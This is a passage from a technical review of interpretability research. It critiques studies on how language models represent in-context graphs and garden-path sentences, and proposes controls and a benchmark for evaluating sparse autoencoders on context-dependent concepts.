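The dot product of the new vectors for "apple" and "sand" is 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83. Their lengths are 1.22 and 1.15, so their cosine similarity is 0.59. "Apple" and "milk", two steps apart, have only "sand" in common, and their similarity is 0.17. "Apple" and "lamp", in opposite corners, have nothing in common, so their similarity stays at 0.

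Principal component analysis of the nine new vectors recovers the grid. It puts "book" at (0, 0), the corner words at (±0.60, ±0.60) and the words in the middle of each side 0.75 from the centre, though the whole picture may be rotated. Linked pairs now account for 20% of the total squared distance between words, down from 33%, so a single averaging step also lowers the Dirichlet energy relative to the overall spread. Arditi obtained a clear 4 × 4 grid in the same way from random vectors of 4,096 numbers.

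The same argument should apply to Park and colleagues' ring, although its prompts consist of pairs of words that are neighbours on the graph. What comes before the first word of a pair has nothing to do with the graph, so over many pairs it adds about the same mixture to every word and leaves the differences between words unchanged.

Arditi acknowledges that the formula is a simplification, because real attention heads transform the information they copy. The formula also doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt.

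Averaging could also explain why TFA's predictable codes show the grid so clearly. A random walk tends to stay in one part of the grid for a while, so the words just before "apple" are likely to come from the top left. An average over recent words will therefore be similar for words that are close together on the grid, even when computed from the words alone, without a language model. TFA's predictable code combines codes from earlier tokens, so it could inherit this similarity. Fair baselines would apply a moving average to an ordinary SAE's codes and to a plain list of the words. If the grid also appears in these averages, the plots do not show that TFA has captured something the model inferred.

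### Do the predictions depend on the geometry?

If the geometry is only a by-product, erasing it should leave the predictions intact. Ransome tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), a blog post replying to Arditi. He combined the main components from ten walks on the same grid into a three-dimensional space and erased that space from the activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while erasing three random dimensions left it at 89.7%. Removing the top 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and erasing the geometry as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing. Ransome concludes that the geometry is part of how copying heads help the model predict neighbours.

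The random control is weak. Three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain on average less than a tenth of a percent of an activation's squared length, whereas the three that Ransome erased are among those that best distinguish the 16 words. Erasing them may have made the words harder to tell apart, which would impair copying even if the model never used the shape of the grid. A better control would erase other directions that separate the same words equally well but do not follow the grid.

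Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that copying and inference about the graph both contribute. They mixed passages from walks on a 4 × 4 grid and a 16-word ring in one prompt, using the same words for both. When the prompt contained equal amounts of each, both shapes appeared in the activations, in separate sets of principal components. They say that an induction circuit would produce a single blend instead, but a blend of two patterns can still show each of them along different directions. Applying Arditi's averaging formula to both graphs at once would show whether it also produces two shapes.

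Kowalyshyn and colleagues also took the last activation from a grid prompt and put it into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. This recovered 86% of the original preference for grid neighbours over ring neighbours at layer 26, and 99% at layer 30. The change also favoured links that had never occurred in the ring prompt, which they regard as evidence against mere copying. But those links could have occurred in the grid prompt that supplied the activation. An induction circuit could already have copied the answer from the grid prompt by layer 30 of 32, so the experiment doesn't rule out copying.

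Their steering experiment, which replaces less, added the average difference between grid and ring activations. This recovered 45% of the preference at the highest strength, while random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. This suggests that the activations contain a general signal for the type of graph. The signal did little for specific links that were missing from the ring prompt. However, their normalised Dirichlet energy for the ring rose slightly as the prompt grew, from 0.785 to 0.828. Lower values are supposed to mean that the model has learned the graph.

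A prompt in which copying pairs of words is less useful would separate the explanations better. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses walks over hidden parent nodes. At each step, only one of the parent's child words, chosen at random, appears in the prompt, so a correct next word may never have followed the current one before. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grids but marks the point at which it becomes possible to copy a word that followed the current one earlier.

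### Can models use what they have learned?

A model that represents the whole graph may still be unable to use that representation for anything except continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

In their first experiment, the walk appeared either in the model's own unfinished response or in the user's message. When it was in the response, the models only had to continue the walk, and they usually named a valid neighbour. When it was in the user's message, a few formatting tokens and the start of an answer came between the last word of the walk and the prediction, and the models performed poorly. The activations reflected the graph about equally well in both cases. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations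 are largely "inert", meaning that the models do not use them for the task. The result also fits Arditi's explanation, since an induction head relies on earlier occurrences of the current token, which in the second case was no longer a word from the graph.

The second experiment required more than copying. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it, and then a new word. In the 3 × 3 grid above, "sand" would become "door". These two words never follow each other in a walk, so the model has to combine links between neighboring words. On 4 × 4 grids, the open models reached about 40% accuracy. When the prompt stated the position of every word, some of these models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The activations also reflected the grid less well during the examples than during the walk.

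Models that write out their reasoning did somewhat better. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, all released in 2025. Some did moderately well on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid explicitly.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that three Qwen3 models performed better when they were given complete worked examples before being asked for the word two steps to the right. Accuracy fell substantially when the examples lacked the walks, lacked the matching instructions, or contained random answers. Lepori and colleagues had earlier seen little benefit from adding solved examples, so the effect may depend on the model or on how the examples are written. In the Qwen3 tests, shuffling the walks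 in the final question reduced accuracy only slightly. If the shuffling broke the links between words, the models must have gotten most of what they needed from the examples.

### Task vectors and standard features

A prompt can also establish a task. After "France: Paris, Spain: Madrid, Japan:", the model has to infer that the next word should be a capital. Park and colleagues cite two 2023 papers, by Hendel and colleagues and by Todd and colleagues, which found that a single vector computed from such examples can encode the task. Adding this task vector to the activations for a new input can make the model carry out the task.

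*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) traced how Gemma-2-2B collects this information from the examples in a prompt. For some tasks, a simple circuit that passes information from each example to the final prediction was largely sufficient. For others, the model first added information from earlier examples to its activations at later ones, especially from the example just before. This included the types of input and output and the task itself. Attention thus puts information about the task into individual activations, where a tool that examines one activation at a time could find it.

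An ordinary SAE should be more likely to capture a task vector than a position on an invented grid. Countries and their capitals appear together in many training texts, so the dictionary can learn a feature for that relation. A position on the grid does not seem to have a fixed direction that the dictionary could learn. When Ransome rearranged the same 16 words, the plane that contained the grid hardly overlapped with the earlier one, so no single feature could represent "top left" in every prompt. At best, an SAE could represent a word's position through weakly active features for its neighbours, and a small sparsity budget might exclude those features. This could be why the SAE codes showed only part of the grid.

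Encoding a task vector with an SAE would test the first half of this prediction. If a few features reconstruct the vector, and adding only those features makes the model perform the task, the dictionary has captured a concept that the prompt established. Ordinary dictionaries have already captured similar concepts, such as the character count in a line and the current topic of a passage. A failure on invented graphs would therefore not show that standard features miss context in general, because a graph also requires directions that change between prompts.

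## Garden-path sentences as a test

The first words of a garden-path sentence suggest one grammatical structure, but a later word shows that the sentence has another. The difficulty in an invented graph is learning links that the model never saw in training, but garden-path sentences are difficult because experience with ordinary text favours the wrong answer. Psychologists use three main types of garden-path sentence to study how people handle ambiguity. The examples below are adapted from *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026). Adding the words or the comma in brackets removes the ambiguity.

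| Type | Example | Likely first reading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative (MV/RR) | The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained calm | The girl feeds the lamb | Someone feeds the girl |
| Missing "that" (NP/S) | The girl found (that) the lamb remained calm | The girl comes across the lamb | The girl learns something about the lamb |
| Missing comma (NP/Z) | When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained calm | The girl attacks the lamb | The lamb stays calm during an attack |

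In all three, "remained" reveals the correct structure. "The old man the boat" belongs to none of these types, because its ambiguity is whether "man" is a noun or a verb.

### Measuring surprise

The surprisal of a word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the word given the text before it. A word with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with probability 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits.

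Suppose that after "The girl fed the lamb", a model gives 95% weight to the reading in which the girl does the feeding and 5% to the correct one, in which she is fed. "Remained" has a probability of 0.2 under the correct reading and zero under the other. Its overall probability is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so its surprisal is 6.6 bits. After "The girl who was fed the lamb", only the correct reading is possible, and the surprisal is 2.3 bits. The ambiguity therefore adds 4.3 bits, which is −log₂ 0.05, and it would add more if the model gave the correct reading less weight.

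Surprisal theory, which Hale proposed in 2001 and Levy developed in 2008, holds that the time people need to process a word rises in proportion to its surprisal. The theory works fairly well for ordinary text, but for garden-path sentences, surprisal from language models predicts a far smaller slowdown than readers show.

Timkey and colleagues describe the best-known evidence, a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues with 2,000 participants. Participants pressed a key to reveal each word, and the time between presses counted as reading time. In reduced-relative sentences, the disambiguating word and the two after it took over 300 milliseconds longer to read than in the unambiguous version. The surprisal of those words in GPT-2 was about 4 bits higher. In ordinary sentences, each extra bit was associated with about 2 milliseconds of extra reading time, so surprisal predicted a slowdown of only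 about 8 milliseconds.

One possible explanation is that language models keep more readings open than people do. Timkey and colleagues tested this with models that predict words together with an explicit grammatical structure, varying the limit on how many structures the models could consider from 1 to 1,000. Tighter limits mostly increased the predicted slowdown, but never by nearly enough. Even removing every structure with the correct reading left the prediction far too small, because the models still gave the disambiguating word too much probability under the wrong reading. People may need another process, such as rereading the sentence. In a 2025 eye-tracking study, Timkey and colleagues found that surprisal could account for the slowdown when readers did not look back, but greatly underestimated how often the disambiguating word made them look back.

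In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) question whether the gap counts against surprisal theory. They fine-tuned GPT-2 so that its surprisal would match people's reading times on garden-path sentences. Before fine-tuning, the smallest GPT-2 predicted 7% to 19% of the human slowdown at the word after the disambiguating one, depending on the sentence type. Afterward, it predicted 73% to 83% on sentences with verbs it had not seen in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on reduced relatives alone also improved predictions for the other two types.

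The result shows that a model's word probabilities can match human slowdowns, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such probabilities. The retrained model was also worse at predicting ordinary text. Yoshida and colleagues did not look at what changed inside the model. Surprisal is a single number per word, and a model could reach the same number with one representation of the sentence or with several. Finding out which it uses requires looking at its activations.

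### Where a revision can appear

A person who misreads "The old man the boat" can return to "man" and read it as a verb. Because attention is causal, a language model's activation at "man" is the same in this sentence as in "The old man slept". Any code computed only from that activation and earlier ones is also the same in both sentences, including an SAE's code and both codes of Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA).

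Any revision has to appear at later tokens, where the model can combine information from "old" and "man" into a representation of the correct structure. If the prompt contains the sentence twice, the second "man" can also draw on the whole first copy. A difference between the activations at the two copies of "man" could be evidence of revision if repeating an unambiguous sentence doesn't produce the same difference.

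### Features that change the preferred reading

Hanna and Mueller (2025), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the SAE features that determine which reading a model prefers. They used Pythia-70m, a small model with six layers, and Gemma-2-2B, with ready-made SAEs for both. Their 72 sentences, 24 of each type, stop just before the disambiguating word. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma fits the garden-path reading, in which the politician signs the bill. The word "was" fits the other reading, in which "the bill" starts a new clause. The difference between the two probabilities gives a rough measure of the model's preference:

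m = p(garden-path continuation) − p(other continuation)

To check this measure, Hanna and Mueller replaced the verb. "Rejected" needs an object, so it allows only the garden-path reading, while "arrived" allows only the other. In both cases, Pythia's probabilities shifted toward the reading the verb allows. With the ambiguous verbs, both models assigned higher probability to the garden-path reading in sentences missing a comma, but to the correct reading in sentences missing "that". Hanna and Mueller left reduced relatives out of their main analysis because neither continuation was likely.

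They then estimated how much m would change if a feature were set to zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they multiplied each feature's value by the average slope of m as the value goes from zero to its actual level. For example, if a feature has the value 3 and m changes by 0.05 per unit on average, the estimated effect is 0.15. For Pythia, they kept features with an effect of more than 0.1 in either direction, 65 for missing-comma sentences and 155 for missing-"that" sentences. For Gemma, they used a slightly higher threshold and kept 182 and 179.

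Hanna and Mueller labelled the features by hand because they found language models poor at describing grammatical ones. Some features had no clear interpretation. In the upper layers, many features respond to grammatical roles. One is active on object nouns, another on the subjects of embedded clauses, and a third wherever a subordinate clause could end. These concepts depend on context because the same noun can be a subject in one sentence and an object in another. In the lower layers, most of the selected features detect particular words. Some respond to "the", which fits both readings equally well but still affects the model's preference. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the models combine grammatical information with shallow heuristics.

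The selected features are far from a complete account of either model's preference. A score of 1 would mean that the features alone reproduce the preference. Pythia's features scored 0.20 for missing-"that" sentences and 3.48 for missing-comma sentences, where they exaggerated the preference. Gemma's scored 0.07 and 0.23. Getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features for Pythia and over a thousand for Gemma.

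To test the grammatical features directly, Hanna and Mueller raised the subject features at "bill" and switched off the object features there. They also moved the end of the clause by raising the clause-end features at "signed" and switching them off at "bill". Pythia then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. The corresponding change for missing-"that" sentences made its predictions favor the garden-path reading. Changing the same number of random features had almost no effect, and the results held on nearly 16,000 more sentences.

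Gemma's preference also reversed for missing-comma sentences. For missing-"that" sentences, the intervention reduced the probability of "was" to about one in a billion but raised the probability of the full stop only to 0.4%, leaving more than 99% on other words. The intervention clearly suppressed the correct reading, but less clearly produced the garden-path one.

### Two readings at once

Hanna and Mueller also asked whether the models represent both readings before the disambiguating word. In Pythia's upper layers, more than half of the features for each reading were active on the ambiguous sentences. Because these two percentages add up to more than 100%, at least some sentences must have activated features for both readings.

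This may not reflect the ambiguity, because an object feature might be weakly active on many nouns, including subjects. Hanna and Mueller measured this only on ambiguous sentences. Repeating the measurement with "rejected" and "arrived" would show whether the features for the wrong reading become inactive when the grammar allows only one reading.

Their second piece of evidence has such a control, and the result weakens their case. They trained probes to predict the grammatical relation between two words from the activations at both. For ambiguous sentences, the probes gave moderate probability to both readings in every layer except the last, where they worked poorly. But the probes also gave some probability to the reading that the grammar excludes for most unambiguous sentences. A probe that splits its probability between two readings therefore doesn't reliably show that the model represents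 both. The probes did depend partly on the features found earlier. In two of the upper layers, 35% to 45% of the features selected for their effect on the continuation were also among the most influential for the probe.

### Answering questions afterwards

The last experiment used complete sentences followed by a question. For example, "The boy fed the chicken smiled" is followed by "Did the boy feed the chicken?", and the correct answer is no. Pythia scored 50%, the same as guessing. Gemma scored 83% on missing-"that" sentences and 71% on missing-comma sentences, so Hanna and Mueller examined only Gemma.

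A model could recover from a garden path through repair or reanalysis. In repair, the model selects at later tokens among features that already encode a reading, such as the object feature at "bill". In reanalysis, it starts again at later tokens from neutral information, such as the words and their parts of speech, and may build new grammatical features.

Hanna and Mueller found little sign of either. They compared the features that affected the choice between "Yes" and "No" with those that had affected the continuation. The overlap was zero for missing-"that" sentences and 0.2% for missing-comma sentences. Many of the most influential features for the questions were unrelated to grammar. Some responded to expressions of agreement, such as "Certainly", and promoted "Yes". Removing the ten strongest continuation features for either reading changed at most about one answer in 48 for the sentence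 type they came from.

The overlap was likely to be low in any case, because the two sets affect different outputs and the first set was incomplete. The removal test is more direct, but it covers only a few features and questions. It suggests that Gemma's answers don't depend much on those ten features, but its activations could still contain the corrected structure. Examining features at the disambiguating word while the model continues the sentence would test revision more directly.

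### Comparing phrases

Lubana and colleagues used garden-path sentences to compare TFA with ordinary SAEs in Gemma-2-2B. They had GPT-5 write 50 sentences with ambiguous subjects, plus an unambiguous version of each. Some unambiguous versions have a different subject, such as "The sailors man the boat". Others add punctuation, which turns "The old train the young fight" into "The old train, the young fight".

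They first grouped the tokens of individual sentences by hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar codes and then joins the resulting groups. In their examples, clustering TFA's predictable codes put "man" with "the boat", as in the correct reading, while clustering the ordinary SAE codes produced groups that fit the misleading reading.

For a comparison across all 100 sentences, they divided each sentence into a subject phrase ("The old"), a verb phrase ("man") and an object phrase ("the boat"). They averaged the codes c over the tokens of each phrase P,

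c̄(P) = (sum of cₜ over the tokens t in P) / (number of tokens in P)

and calculated the cosine similarity between these averages. Lubana and colleagues reasoned that nothing settles the structure until the object phrase arrives, so the model has to store every valid reading in the same representation. They therefore expected the similarity between subject and verb to be about the same in garden-path sentences and controls, and the verb to be much more similar to the object than to the subject. The similarities of the SAE codes and TFA's novel codes varied a good deal between the two kinds of sentence, while those of the predictable codes barely changed. They take this stability as a sign that the predictable component captures what a model needs to parse such sentences.

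The prediction of equal subject-verb similarity in the two sentences does not follow from the reasoning. In "The sailors man the boat", the subject already makes "man" a likely verb, so there is little ambiguity to store. If the code at "man" held two readings in the garden-path sentence and one in the control, the codes should differ, so the similarities need not be equal. The similarity also depends only on tokens up to the verb. It would be the same if the sentence were "The old man slept", so it can't show that the code reflects the correct reading.

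### What a plain average would show

Equal similarities could also come from a code that ignores grammar. As with the invented graphs, a useful baseline is a plain average of everything before the current word. Suppose every word has its own code of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The average at "man" covers "The" and "old", and the average at the next "the" also covers "man". If one average covers k words and a later one covers m words, including those k, their cosine similarity is √(k/m).

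| Pair of tokens | Words averaged at each | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "old" and "man" | 1 and 2 | 0.71 |
| "man" and "the" | 2 and 3 | 0.82 |
| "the" and "boat" | 3 and 4 | 0.87 |
| "man" and "boat" | 2 and 4 | 0.71 |

Clustering by average similarity would first join "the" and "boat", then add "man" and finally "old". This groups the verb with its object, as in the correct reading, although the codes contain no grammatical information. Averaging over phrases gives a similarity of 0.79 between verb and object and 0.71 between verb and subject. "The sailors man the boat" has the same number of words, so this baseline gives the same results for it as for the garden-path sentence.

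TFA's attention weights depend on the words, so its predictable code is not a plain average. The differences between neighbouring averages would also be much smaller in sentences of 20 to 40 tokens, the length Lubana and colleagues report. But the baseline shows that the observed stability doesn't require sensitivity to grammar. The constant part that may make up much of the predictable component would also make the code look stable. Lubana and colleagues subtracted the mean code for stories, but don't mention doing so for this test.

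Hanna and Mueller's unambiguous fragments could help decide between the explanations. "The bill" is the object in "After the politician rejected the bill" but not in "After the politician arrived the bill", so a code that tracks grammar should relate the verb to "bill" differently in the two. If the predictable code shows no more difference than a change of verb normally causes, insensitivity to grammar is the more likely explanation.

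If a code holds both readings, its support for each should also shift as the sentence goes on. A probe trained on unambiguous sentences could score how strongly the code at each token supports the noun and verb readings of "man". At "man", the scores for "The old man the boat" should be more evenly divided than those for "The sailors man the boat". By "boat", the scores for both sentences should favour the verb. Since the probes in Hanna and Mueller's study gave divided scores even on unambiguous sentences, the difference between the two sentences matters more than the scores themselves. An insensitive code would show neither the difference at "man" nor the later agreement.

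### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies' SAE results differ but may be compatible. Lubana and colleagues report that ordinary SAE codes follow the misleading reading, whereas Hanna and Mueller found SAE features for both readings and used them to change the model's preference. Clustering compares whole codes, in which features for the current word can outweigh a single feature for its context. If a subject feature replaced the object feature at "bill", the clusters might barely change, even if the replacement were enough to change the model's next word.

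Hanna and Mueller selected features from many parts of the model for their effect on the output, and stopped each sentence before the disambiguating word. Lubana and colleagues, by contrast, used complete sentences and a single layer, and most of their examples depend on whether a word is a noun or a verb. Their result shows that the similarities between whole SAE codes don't follow the correct structure, but the codes may still contain that structure.

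Conversely, the predictable codes may group words correctly without containing anything the model uses. Both studies include Gemma-2-2B, so an intervention could test this. A researcher could take the predictable component at "bill" from the fragment with "arrived", put it into the fragment with "signed", and see whether "was" becomes more likely relative to the comma. The change would have to be larger than the change produced by a replacement from another fragment with an ambiguous verb.

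## Designing a benchmark for context-dependent concepts

The tests on invented graphs and garden-path sentences are small, and most were designed for a single comparison. A shared benchmark would make it easier to compare dictionaries, but existing benchmarks mainly target concepts that belong to a word or a whole text.

### What the existing benchmarks label

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics. The table shows what each metric tests and which stretch of text it evaluates.

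| Metric | What it tests | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well from the reconstruction | Every token, averaged |
| Description score | Whether a written description predicts when a feature is active | A short text |
| Sparse probing | Whether one to five features identify a concept, such as a person's profession | A whole text |
| RAVEL | Whether features can change one fact about Paris and leave others alone | A name |
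| Absorption | Whether a feature for a first letter misses some words | A word |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology | Exam questions |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing features stops a profession classifier from relying on gender | A whole text |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one class's features harms only that class's probe | A whole text |

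None of these metrics tests whether a feature becomes active where a concept starts to apply and stays active until the concept stops applying. Suppose a customer asks for a refund at token 100 of a 300-token chat, and the word "refund" appears four times after that. If the researcher takes the feature's highest value in each chat, a feature for the word alone can perfectly separate such chats from chats that never mention refunds. But it is active at only 4 of the 200 tokens after the request, or 2%.

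In the SAEBench results, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but did best on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity budgets. Smaller differences are hard to trust because scores vary with the random seed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the metrics five times on one unchanged SAE with different seeds, then used the spread to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. For sparse probing with one feature, this minimum difference was 3.5 points with the original 5 datasets, but only 0.4 points with the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 features removed, it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

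Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several other measures, each seed produced a different winner. A researcher who trained each variant once would have reported a ranking that mostly reflected the seed.

AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) includes a steering test. According to Chanin's summary, SAE features steered models less well than two simpler methods, which were writing an instruction in the prompt and adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Wang and colleagues followed AxBench's method in their own steering test, adding a feature's direction throughout the prompt and the generated text. This kind of test shows whether a direction can produce a concept, but not whether the feature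 tracks where the concept applies in a given text.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also from 2025, comes closer to what a benchmark for context-dependent concepts needs. One of its two tracks uses interventions to test whether a method can locate a variable that the model uses to solve a task. On this track, SAE features did no better than the individual numbers in the activation, and a method trained with labels did best. However, the tasks are short prompts, so they do not test whether a code tracks a concept through a passage.

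### A good description of the wrong concept

Automated scoring of descriptions needs no labelled concepts, which makes it popular for new dictionaries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a language model reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description. A second model receives the description and 100 new texts, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random texts that do not. The score is the share of texts for which the second model correctly predicts whether the feature is active.

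This procedure tests the description against the feature, not against any concept the researcher had in mind. A feature for the word "wait" can get a nearly perfect score with the description "the word *wait*", even if the researcher wanted a feature that detects backtracking.

A description can also score well while missing what a context-dependent feature does. Suppose a feature is active at every token after a refund request, but the describing model sees only excerpts that begin after the request. It might describe the feature as "customer-service chats". If the 50 inactive texts are random, few of them will be customer-service chats, so the second model would get nearly all 100 predictions right. If they instead come from the same chats before the request, it would predict activity in all 100 texts and score 50%. The inactive examples for context-dependent concepts therefore need to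 share the topic and vocabulary of the active ones.

### PS-Eval: one word with two meanings

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) use contrasts of this kind in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. Their benchmark, PS-Eval, contains 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a target word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. "Space", for instance, has different meanings in "The astronauts walked in outer space without a tether" and "The space between his teeth". Minegishi and colleagues took the pairs from an older dataset, Word-in-Context, and kept only those whose target word is a single token in GPT-2 small.

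For each sentence in a pair, the benchmark finds the SAE feature with the highest value at the target word. If both sentences have the same top feature, the SAE counts as treating the word's meanings as the same. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that have the same meaning, and F1 combines precision with recall.

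Minegishi and colleagues tested three openly available SAEs, and the table adds two artificial cases for comparison. The specificity of the real SAEs can be calculated from their accuracy and recall because the two kinds of pair are equally common.

| SAE | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
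| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Same top feature for every pair | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Random top feature | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With 1,112 pairs, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the results for Pythia and Gemma are indistinguishable from guessing. The target words were selected using GPT-2's vocabulary, so Pythia and Gemma may have split some of them into several tokens. Even the SAE for GPT-2 small had the same top feature for 62% of the pairs with different meanings.

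The artificial cases also show that F1 is a poor measure here. An SAE that ignores meaning scores 0.67, higher than the real SAEs for Pythia and Gemma. This matters because Minegishi and colleagues compare SAE designs mainly by F1. In their experiments on the fourth layer of GPT-2 small, ReLU SAEs did best, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although a caption in their appendix puts JumpReLU first. The TopK SAEs had budgets of 96 to 384 features for 768-dimensional activations, so the result may not apply to the much smaller budgets common elsewhere.

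Other comparisons are more reliable. Accuracy rose with dictionary size until the dictionary had about 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. An autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty did worse on accuracy, recall, precision and F1.

Specificity began to rise at about the sixth of the model's twelve layers and was highest for SAEs trained on the output of attention. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish meanings. This is plausible, since only attention can bring in information from the rest of the sentence. But the SAEs for attention output also had a lower F1, and random features also have high specificity and low F1. Features that vary for reasons unrelated to meaning could produce the same pattern.

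As Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge, the top feature may reflect something other than the word's meaning. A feature for the word "space" could be the strongest in both sentences while weaker features distinguish the meanings. A sparse probe would find those weaker features, so PS-Eval may underestimate what the codes contain. PS-Eval is also an easy test of context in one respect, because the clue is usually in the same short sentence and both meanings are common in training texts, so a dictionary can learn a fixed feature for each. An SAE could pass without being able to follow a speaker or a scene through a long text.

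### Synthetic data with known features

In a real model, nobody knows the full list of concepts that a dictionary should find. *SynthSAEBench* instead uses artificial activations that combine 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some concepts tend to occur together, and 10,880 of the concepts form hierarchies in which a specific concept, such as a breed of dog, can be present only when a more general one is.

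No SAE design recovered the known features perfectly, and good reconstruction was a poor guide to how well a design recovered them. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their features one after another, had the lowest reconstruction error but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worse but matched the true features better. Chanin used the same data to check some of the SAEBench metrics. Dictionaries closer to the true features mostly scored better on sparse probing. But on spurious correlation removal, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

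The generator draws each activation independently, so the order of the activations carries no information. The same is true of the simpler synthetic data that Korznikov and colleagues generated. A method that uses neighbouring tokens therefore cannot gain anything from them in either test. The tests can show whether such a method damages ordinary features, but not whether it recovers context.

A small change would add dependence between positions. One feature would have a 98% chance of staying active at the next token, so that it lasts 50 tokens on average, and a chance of about 1 in 2,450 of starting when it is inactive. Another feature would be active at random at 2% of tokens. Both would be active 2% of the time, so an ordinary SAE should recover them equally well. If a temporal method recovers the first feature better, the advantage must come from its use of neighbouring tokens. This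 change would cover topics and scenes, but a running count or an invented graph would need a different generator.

### What random dictionaries can achieve

Another check is to compare a trained dictionary with one whose training is heavily restricted. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of SAEs at random values. In one version, the feature directions stayed random and training changed only the encoder. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random and training changed only its thresholds and the feature directions. A "soft-frozen" version let each feature direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting vector at 0.8 or more.

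On Gemma-2-2B, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance. The soft-frozen version explained 79%, and the two frozen versions explained 58% and 60%. With BatchTopK SAEs, the average description score was 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. A single-feature probe was 70% accurate with both trained directions and completely random ones, and 65% accurate with a random encoder.

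A soft-frozen dictionary can still learn a good deal in training, because a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept's direction at right angles to that point. The fully frozen versions are a stricter test. They did clearly worse at reconstruction, and on RAVEL they scored about 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training. The probing result is the most worrying, because random directions did as well as trained ones. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

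Korznikov and colleagues also show that an SAE can reconstruct data well without learning the right features. In their synthetic data, where some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. One of them, TopK, recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Claims about T-SAE, TFA and chunk-level SAEs rest partly on reconstruction and readable descriptions, so each method needs a frozen version for comparison. A frozen T-SAE, for example, would show how much the smoothness of its high-level features depends on learned directions.

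In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues instead replaced the language model with an untrained one. This control is particularly useful for studying context because attention mixes earlier tokens into each activation even when the weights are random. Neighbouring activations could therefore resemble each other although the model has learned nothing about language. If a code separates passages as well in an untrained model as in a trained one, the separation isn't evidence of a learned concept.

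### A worked benchmark item

The following item combines controls from the studies described so far. It is an illustration, not an established standard. The concept is who has an object after it has changed hands. Each text starts with one of four sentences that contain the same seven words:

| | First sentence | Last name mentioned | Who has the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The key went from Ann to Tom. | Tom | Tom |
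| B | The key went from Tom to Ann. | Ann | Ann |
| C | The key went to Ann from Tom. | Tom | Ann |
| D | The key went to Tom from Ann. | Ann | Tom |

Each text then continues "It rained all day. The key is now with". The researcher checks that all versions have the same number of tokens, then reads the activation at "with", the 16th word in each. The current token and its position are therefore identical, and only the order of the earlier words determines the answer. Other items use different objects and different weather sentences. The researcher trains a probe on some items to predict whether Tom has the object and tests it on the rest, with the usual controls.

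Adding an opening such as "It was a quiet Sunday in the village and nobody had much to do" puts the same context at another position, moving "with" from the 16th word to the 30th. The answer stays the same, so a probe trained on the short texts should still work. Adding the words after the first sentence instead would also increase the distance between "with" and the clue, and activations tend to be less alike the farther apart they are, whatever they encode.

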